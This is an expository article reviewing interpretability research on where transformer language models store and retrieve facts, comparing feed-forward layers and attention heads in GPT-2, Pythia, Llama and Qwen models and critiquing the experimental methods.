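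The heads did more than copy the most prominent word. When the researchers applied the output step to the subject's vector at the moment of extraction, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average among roughly 50,000 tokens. After attention, it ranked first. The linear maps fitted by Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the answer may already have been present in a form that the output step doesn't read directly. Extraction also depended on the earlier enrichment. When the researchers gave the upper attention layers a subject vector from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

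Feed-forward layers can also produce the answer at the last position. For 31.3% of prompts, the output of at least one feed-forward layer there ranked the answer first, sometimes after attention had already done so. The three-step account describes the most common way these two models produce the answer, but they seem to use other ways for some prompts.

### Answers in the attention heads

Geva and colleagues found signs that attention doesn't always get the answer from the subject's vector. For each head, they calculated which output tokens its value-output matrices favour when the input is the embedding of a given token:

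G = Eᵀ W_O W_V E,

where the columns of E are the token embeddings. An entry of G is the score that the head gives to one token when it reads another. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten highest-scoring outputs for one of the tokens in the subject's name. In GPT-2 XL, these pairs were spread over 150 heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45, and the most frequent of these heads contained hundreds of them.

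They conclude that attention weights also store facts. Ten tokens are only one in 5,000 of the vocabulary, so a random answer would rarely make the list for any one head. But G also depends on the embeddings. If a head copies its input, W_O W_V is close to the identity matrix, and G measures how similar the two tokens' embeddings are. "France" and "Paris" could then form a pair because their embeddings are similar, even if the head contained no facts. Heads also normally read vectors that many layers have changed, not bare embeddings, so the calculation only approximates what they do.

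### Tests on newer models

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J are old and small by current standards. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared feed-forward and attention layers in more recent models while developing a method to reduce false statements. Their main analysis covers versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen with 7 or 8 billion parameters. For trivia questions that a model could answer, they set the outputs of either the feed-forward or the attention layers to zero in seven consecutive blocks and measured how far the answer's log probability fell.

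| Outputs set to zero | Fall in the answer's log-probability | The answer becomes less likely by a factor of about |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 9.6 | 15,000 |
| Attention | 3.9 | 47 |
| Both | 8.4 | 4,600 |

The last column assumes natural logarithms. Feed-forward layers clearly matter more in this test. The damage was mostly to names, numbers and answers, while words such as "the" and "of" were hardly affected.

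The size of the difference is harder to interpret. Feed-forward layers in these models have at least four times as many weights as attention layers, so removing them takes out much more of the network. Removing the attention and feed-forward outputs together also did less damage than removing the feed-forward outputs alone, which should not happen if the scores measured how much each component stores. Perhaps some of the damage arises when the remaining attention layers process abnormal inputs.

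Ryu and colleagues found that unusually large falls were more common for words the model had made up than for other words in the same answers. A strong dependence on the feed-forward layers is therefore not evidence that they contain a correct fact.

The feed-forward effect peaked at layers 12–18 in Llama and Qwen and at layers 20–26 in Mistral, though it was more spread out in Qwen. The researchers left out the first eight layers because they expected those to handle general language processing. These include some of the early layers where Geva and colleagues found the subject's vector being enriched, so the peaks can't show where recall begins. The balance between attention and feed-forward layers may also differ between model families, since *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports a larger role for attention in Qwen models.

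In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what each neuron adds to the model's output and switched neurons off to see which facts depend on them. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so researchers could still see how the model reached its answer.

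The trained models fall between the two hand-built kinds of feed-forward layer, one with a neuron for each country and one with every fact spread over all the neurons. Their facts are spread out, but the individual contributions make sense.

One neuron in a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B raises the score of "John" both when the prompt asks who wrote the fourth Gospel and when it is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. Its output alone doesn't show which fact it is helping to recall. Its input weights determine when it becomes active, but earlier layers build the vectors that those weights act on. The association between the Gospel and its author is therefore probably not stored in this neuron alone.

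Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found much smaller groups of neurons that could change an answer. The model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of feed-forward neurons represented individual steps, such as going from the city to its state, and manipulating them changed the model's output. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Shone and Dunlap's result, because pushing a model towards a new answer may take only a few neurons, while removing an old one means disabling every route to it.

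Neurons also seem to affect a model's predictions mainly when they are strongly active. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero at every step in a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The test measured general language prediction, so it doesn't show how many neurons are involved in recalling a fact. But the result makes it more plausible that researchers can trace the recall of a particular fact through a manageable number of neurons.

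A model can also stop giving an answer without losing the underlying knowledge. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied models trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity information. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the information rather than remove it.

### Why the lookup comes earlier than in the toy model

These experiments agree with the toy feed-forward construction that feed-forward layers can do the looking up. They differ on when it happens.

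| | Toy construction | Common route in pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| First | Attention brings the subject and the relation to the end of the prompt | Feed-forward layers add information about the subject at its last token |
| Second | The feed-forward layer looks up the pair | Attention brings the relation to the end of the prompt |
| Third | | Attention uses the relation to extract the answer |

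A one-layer transformer can't follow the second route, because its only attention step comes before its feed-forward step. Nothing can then carry what the feed-forward layer adds at "Space Needle" to the end of the prompt. Attention can pass on information about the subject only if the subject's embedding already contains it or the head's own value-output matrices supply it. One-layer models therefore have to look up the pair at the end of the prompt, or store the facts in the embeddings or in attention.

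Two layers are enough for the early lookup, since the first feed-forward layer can enrich the subject and attention in the second layer can extract the answer. In *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), causal tracing on a two-layer toy model trained on artificial facts gave higher scores to the first feed-forward layer than to the second, much as in larger models. GPT-J would need two layers even for the toy construction's order, in which the feed-forward layer uses what attention has just fetched, because attention and the feed-forward layer in each GPT-J block work in parallel from the same input.

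The early lookup has a disadvantage. Because the model reads from left to right, the vector at the end of "The Space Needle" can't depend on the words that come next, which could be "is in downtown" or "was designed by". To finish the lookup there, the model would have to put the answers to all the questions that might follow into that vector. In "the capital of France is", the relation comes first, so the model could in principle look up the pair at "France".

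A rough calculation shows how much the answers interfere with each other when they are all kept in one vector. Suppose each relation has its own random rotation of the d-dimensional space. The feed-forward layers apply the matching rotation to each of the subject's R answer vectors and write the sum. A head for "capital" reverses the rotation for that relation. This recovers the vector for the right answer, which scores about 1, plus R − 1 other vectors that point in random directions. Together, these vectors give each wrong answer a score with a typical size of √(R/d), positive or negative.

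GPT-2 XL has d = 1,600 and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest score of any wrong answer would be roughly as follows.

| Relations held in the vector | Typical error | Highest wrong score among 50,000 tokens | Highest wrong score among 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 1.06 | 0.69 |

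With 100 relations, some wrong token would usually score higher than the right answer. If the relation has already narrowed the choice to 200 plausible answers, such as capital cities, the right one still scores highest most of the time. The toy construction avoids this problem because its feed-forward layer receives the relation and returns a single answer. The construction's d only has to be large enough to tell the subjects, relations and answers apart.

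The limit comes from the simple way of reading the vector, not from a lack of room. The answers to 100 questions with 200 possible answers each amount to about 760 bits, or half a bit for each of the vector's 1,600 numbers. Training might find a more compact code than random rotations. But the calculation assumes that a head can read and write all 1,600 dimensions, whereas a head in GPT-2 XL passes on only 64 numbers, so one relation might need several heads. The residual stream also has to carry other information, such as grammar. This kind of crowding probably explains why Ravfogel and colleagues' smallest toy models so often answered the wrong question about the right subject.

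The early lookup doesn't seem to require more feed-forward weights. In the toy construction, S × R stored pairs add an error of about √(S·R/(m·d)), so the product m·d has to be somewhat larger than the number of facts. With the early lookup, the layer stores only S pairs, one for each subject, but each output contains R answers and causes √R times as much interference, so the error is again about √(S·R/(m·d)). The early lookup also needs a wider residual stream and attention heads that can read out each relation. Those heads work for every subject, so their number doesn't have to grow with S.

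A deep model could use different orders for different facts. It could look up the most commonly needed properties at the subject's last token and look up others once the relation is known. In nearly a third of Geva and colleagues' prompts, feed-forward layers produced the answer at the last position. These layers may have been looking up facts after the relation was known, although some of them probably only strengthened an answer that attention had already extracted.

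## Evidence that attention weights in pretrained models hold facts too

Experiments on pretrained models mostly suggest that feed-forward layers look up facts and attention carries the answer to the end of the prompt. But the heads that carry the answer also have value-output matrices, which hold all the facts in the toy attention-only model. Attention in pretrained models may hold some facts too, since contributions from heads in the middle and upper layers add up to favor the answer, much as they do in the toy model, and some models depend strongly on attention in their first few layers.

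### Heads that vote for answers

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, measured how much each part of a model adds to the score of the right answer. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so apart from a rescaling step, the score is a sum of separate contributions. If u is the answer's output embedding, a head that reads from position s contributes

u · (aₛ W_O W_V xₛ).

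This formula shows how much of a head's vote for "Italy" comes from the word "Colosseum" and how much from "country".

The researchers worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B, a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, and found similar heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and a larger Pythia model. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "The Colosseum is in the country of", and kept only prompts for which the right answer was among the model's ten highest-scoring tokens. They called a head a subject head if at least ten times as much of its contribution to the right answer's score came from the subject as from the relation, and a relation head if the reverse was true. They called heads in between mixed heads.

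| Source of votes | What it promotes | Share of the right answer's score | Probability of the right country without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | Some attributes of the subject | 18% | 17% |
| Relation heads | Many possible answers to the relation | 24% | 2% |
| Mixed heads | Both | 27% | 9% |
| Feed-forward layers | Many possible answers to the relation | 30% | 21% |

The shares are averages over all ten relations and leave out several components that lowered the right answer's score. The last column covers only the seven prompts about which country a landmark is in. The intact model typically gave the right country a probability of about 60%. These probabilities follow from the reported average losses, assuming the losses are in nats. The researchers removed only each component's direct contribution to the final score, because later layers often compensate when a component's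 whole output is missing.

Subject heads specialise in categories such as sports or countries, and most of them promote answers from their category whether or not the prompt calls for it. After "Michael Jordan is from the country of", a sports head still promotes "basketball". The output of relation heads is largely independent of the subject. When the prompt calls for a capital, they promote London, Paris and Delhi whatever the country. The feed-forward layers at the end of the prompt do the same. When the prompt called for the Eiffel Tower's country, their combined output gave the highest scores to Niger, the beginning of "Burkina Faso" and Georgia, and didn't particularly favour France.

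Relation heads and feed-forward layers therefore can't determine whether the model answers Italy or France. They raise the scores of countries relative to "Rome", "ancient" and other words connected with the Colosseum, while the heads that read the subject raise Italy's score relative to other countries. In the model's final ranking for this prompt, Italy came first, Albania second and Rome third. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) found that heads in newer Llama and Qwen models also carry information about the relation. A simple classifier could tell which of five relations a text was about with roughly 90% accuracy from the outputs of individual heads just before the answer, but with only about 65% accuracy from what those heads had read from the last token of the subject.

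One of the mixed heads, head 22 in layer 23 of Pythia-2.8B, cast these votes for the Colosseum prompt:

| Token | Vote from "The Colosseum" | Vote from "is in the country of" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 0.960 | 0.304 | 1.257 |
| Rome | 0.722 | 0.220 | 0.938 |

The totals are slightly smaller than the sums, presumably because the head also attends to the word "Fact:", which begins every prompt. This head alone puts Italy only about 0.3 ahead of Rome, and other heads and the feed-forward layers increase that lead.

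### How closely this matches the toy construction

In the voting construction of Nichani and colleagues, "France" raises the score of every answer about France and "capital" raises the score of every capital, so only Paris gets both increases. The heads in Pythia follow the same principle. Chughtai and colleagues took the outputs of the five most important relation heads from a prompt about one athlete and inserted them while the model processed a prompt about another. On average, this didn't make the model worse at naming the sport, so the scores these heads add don't seem to depend on the athlete.

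However, a toy head handles a group of subjects and raises the scores of all their answers, whereas a subject head in Pythia handles one category of answers for many subjects. Pythia's arrangement is closer to the other toy design, in which each relation has its own head, except that most of Pythia's subject heads don't switch off when the prompt is about something else. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of heads whose attention to the subject depended on the relation in an interpretable way, and all of them dealt with countries.

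Pythia's votes are also less independent than the toy votes. In a model with many layers, the words that express the relation can pick up information from the subject before a later head reads them. In the Colosseum example, "Italy" got the highest vote even from the words "is in the country of". Blocking all of these words except the last from attending to the subject moved Italy down to 16th place among the votes from those words. The same test left France and India in first place for the Eiffel Tower and the Taj Mahal. In the larger Pythia model, one relation head promoted the right sport for each athlete, but only when the relation words could attend to the athlete's name.

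This mixing may be necessary, because separate votes alone can't store the facts about Astrid and Diana, who moved in opposite directions between Singapore and Malaysia. The 106 prompts hardly test this. Two of the ten relations have countries as answers, but in the researchers' examples one is about landmarks and the other about people, so no subject needs two different countries. The results show that models use voting for facts where it works, but they don't establish that voting is enough for facts in general.

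The biggest difference between the toy heads and those in Pythia is where the facts could be stored. The toy heads read bare, frozen embeddings, which contain no facts, so the facts must be in the attention weights. The heads in Pythia read vectors that a dozen or more layers have already changed. Chughtai and colleagues describe subject heads as extracting attributes that earlier feed-forward layers have added. A head can raise the score of the right answer this way without storing any facts.

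### Holding an answer or passing it on

Suppose early layers have added a vector for "Paris" to the residual stream at the "France" token. One kind of head could respond to the France component of the stream and write "Paris", so its matrices would store the France–Paris pair. Another kind could copy the Paris component to the output, and would do the same for any other capital. Both kinds write "Paris" on the normal input, but changing the input can show which kind a head is.

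| What the head reads | Head that holds the pair | Head that passes the answer on |
|---|---|---|
| France, with Paris added by earlier layers | Paris | Paris |
| The bare embedding of "France" | Paris | Nothing useful |
| France, with the added Paris replaced by Rome | Paris | Rome |

Chughtai and colleagues applied value-output matrices directly to subject vectors. One head produced "Switzerland" for Roger Federer and "Italy" for the Colosseum, and another produced "tennis" for Federer and "fight" for the Colosseum. But they used vectors that earlier layers had already enriched, so these results correspond to the first row of the table and are consistent with both kinds of head. The same uncertainty applies to relation heads, because earlier layers could have added the names of countries to the vector for "country".

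Attention heads appear to have enough room to store facts. A head in GPT-2 XL reads vectors of 1,600 numbers and passes on 64. It could hold roughly 1,600 × 64, or about 100,000, pairs with different answers, according to the toy model's estimate for single matrices and ignoring logarithmic factors. Storing the world's capitals would use very little of that capacity.

Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, ran the bare-embedding test on every head of six models, including GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. They scored all output tokens for each input embedding, much as Geva and colleagues had done for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. They checked 20 relations, such as country to capital and verb to past tense. A head counted as performing a relation if the right answer ranked in the top 10 for at least 15% of the pairs, or in the top 25 for the Llama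 models, which have larger vocabularies.

They found such heads, mostly in the middle and upper layers. For each relation, they then zeroed the outputs of the highest-scoring heads and asked the model questions that require that relation.

| Relation | Accuracy before | Relation's heads removed | Random heads removed | Other tasks, relation's heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 97% | 0% | 95% | 90% |
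| Country to language | 100% | 8% | 96% | 89% |

The model thus needed the heads that turn a country's bare embedding into its capital. The two findings support each other, because a head that only passed on an answer could also be necessary, but it would not be expected to produce "Paris" from a bare embedding. In Llama 3.1 8B, the test on bare embeddings also predicted well what heads write when they process actual text. The correlation across heads was 0.85 for capitals, though it was below 0.5 for matching products to companies and works to locations.

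This is probably the best evidence that attention weights in pretrained models hold facts, but it has gaps. As in the earlier calculation by Geva and colleagues, a head that merely copies its input could seem to hold the pair "France" and "Paris" if the two words have similar embeddings. Elhelo and Geva compared the scores with those of randomly initialised heads, which guards against chance but not against similar embeddings. A better control would be to compare the embeddings directly, without the head, and check how often the right answer still makes the list. Trained embeddings can also contain a subject's answers outright, as in the toy models of Ravfogel and colleagues, and a head would then only have to select one.

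The test can also miss facts that a head does hold, because the head may respond to "France" only after earlier layers have changed its vector. Some researchers therefore pass the embeddings through the first feed-forward layer before applying the head, but this layer could itself add facts. Elhelo and Geva also used only pairs in which both words are single tokens, which includes countries but excludes "Eiffel Tower" and most people's names. Their result provides little evidence about the many rarer facts that a model stores about subjects with longer names.

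Some factual recall in pretrained models involves attention to unprocessed embeddings. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for the smallest sets of layers that must process a subject's name before the model can answer. About 15% of these sets required attention from later words to the name in the first layer, before any layer had changed the name's embedding. The researchers call this unexpected, since the embedding shouldn't contain the answer yet. The first layer's heads might turn the name into an answer, as in the toy model, or they might copy the name to a position where later layers look up the answer.

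### Early attention in Qwen models

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* concerns a different part of the process, the first few layers at the last subject token. Earlier experiments on GPT models had found that feed-forward layers matter most there. The researchers tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Some were Llama or Qwen models that DeepSeek had "distilled", meaning trained further on the output of its R1 model. For each model, they used 100 facts that it recalled correctly.

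The first experiment used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject and then restores selected outputs to their normal values. Restoring early feed-forward outputs helped most in the GPT and Llama models. In the Qwen models, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, concentrated around the fourth layer. GPT-2 Large was an exception in its family, because its early attention layers also contributed substantially.

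The second experiment gave a different result. The researchers restored the whole vector at the last subject token but held either the attention or the feed-forward output at its noisy value, in the layer where that component's effect was most concentrated. They call this severing. The table shows how much of the benefit of restoring the vector severing removed.

| Model | Attention severed | Feed-forward layer severed |
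|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, attention matters least in the two Qwen models, where restoration had made it look most important. The researchers conclude that severing doesn't suppress attention properly, because information can bypass a blocked attention layer.

They therefore added a knockout experiment, setting the attention or feed-forward outputs to zero at the last subject token, over five consecutive layers at a time. They then used Geva and colleagues' measure, which counts how many of the subject vector's top 50 tokens relate to the subject, but also accepted tokens that only resembled the Wikipedia words in meaning. They plot the results as curves and call the larger drops substantial, without stating their size.

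| Models | Early layers whose removal caused a substantial drop |
|---|---|
| Most GPT models | Feed-forward |
| Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.1-8B | Feed-forward |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attention |
| Most Qwen models | Attention |
| Distilled Llama-8B | Feed-forward |
| Distilled Qwen-1.5B | Attention |
| Distilled Qwen-14B | Both |
| Distilled Qwen-7B | No consistent pattern |

They conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in early attention layers. The exceptions make a simple rule about model families doubtful, and 100 facts per model are too few to explain them. For Llama-3.2-3B, restoration showed no clear role for attention, but the knockout did. The knockout counts words related to the subject, so it doesn't show whether the model could still recall the fact.

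### Assembling a name

Early attention could matter simply because it combines the tokens of a name. "Space Needle" takes several tokens, and without early attention, the vector at the last one represents only the final piece of the name. The feed-forward layers there then can't recognise the tower, and the words that match the vector will have little to do with the tower. A knockout of early attention would therefore cause a large drop even if attention held no facts about the tower.

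This explanation also reconciles the first two experiments. Restoring attention's output in a noisy run brings back the earlier part of the name, so the feed-forward layers can look up the facts. A whole vector restored after that point already contains the name, so later attention at that position is hardly necessary, but the feed-forward layers still have to do the lookup. GPT and Llama models must assemble names too, but their attention effects were spread more evenly over the layers. Qwen models may assemble names mostly in a few layers, which would make those layers stand out.

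The researchers tested a version of this idea by repeating the restoration experiment with 100 subjects whose names are single tokens. Early attention was still more important in the two Qwen models they tested than in the GPT models. Single-token names don't need to be assembled, so assembly can't be the whole explanation.

The result still doesn't show that attention stores facts. In this experiment the noise affects only the subject's one token, so any information about the subject in the restored attention output must ultimately come from that token's vector. A head could have turned the vector into facts, but it could also have copied it, and a clean copy of "France" would be enough to restore the answer in a noisy run. A knockout would be more informative for single-token subjects, because the original vector stays in the residual stream and the model can do without the copy. The researchers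 didn't report this test.

Hochman and colleagues provide another reason to doubt that models always assemble the full name first. They inserted vectors from the layers needed for recall into a separate prompt that makes the model spell out whatever a vector represents. The full name appeared for only 13% of facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 9% in Qwen3 8B. This is only weak evidence, however, because a vector may identify a subject well enough for a lookup without letting the model spell out the name.

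### Attempts to explain and repeat the Qwen result

No single architectural feature explains why Qwen models differ. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* compares feed-forward width, number of heads, attention type, tokeniser and vocabulary size. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-14B have feed-forward layers of nearly the same width, 14,336 and 13,824 neurons, and both let several heads share keys and values. Yet the Llama model depends mostly on early feed-forward layers, while the Qwen model depends mostly on early attention. The distilled models generally behave like the models they came from, so the pattern probably arises during the original training and survives later training on other text.

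Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, partly confirmed the result. They traced fact recall in two ordinary models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and in two diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of always predicting the next one. The Qwen test used more than 650 facts. Early attention contributed in Qwen, but not noticeably in Llama or one of the diffusion models. It also contributed in the other diffusion model, Dream, which started from Qwen's weights, so the effect persisted after training changed what the model predicts.

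However, early feed-forward layers were the main site in all four models, including Qwen, and Park and Jo describe the attention effect as secondary. Their knockouts covered only feed-forward layers in the two diffusion models, so they didn't repeat the comparison on which the stronger claim depends. Until someone does, the safer conclusion is that Qwen models use early attention in addition to early feed-forward layers, not instead of them.

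The 17-model comparison recommends that methods for editing facts in Qwen models target attention, but it includes no such edits. Park and Jo changed facts in both ordinary and diffusion models by editing feed-forward weights. This isn't strong evidence against storage in attention, because Hase and colleagues found that edits can succeed in layers where tracing doesn't locate the fact. For the same reason, a successful edit to Qwen's attention weights would not prove that those weights had held the original fact.

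Backup routes may be one reason these methods disagree. Hochman and colleagues found a second set of layers that could produce the same answer, usually deeper in the network, for 80% of 2,000 facts in Llama 3.1 8B and 83% in Qwen3 8B. Blocking one route may therefore have little effect, while restoring one may have a large effect even if the model has another. They tested whole layers, each with its attention and feed-forward parts together, so the two routes could differ in which part holds the fact. They also couldn't tell whether the model uses the second route when nothing interferes with the first.
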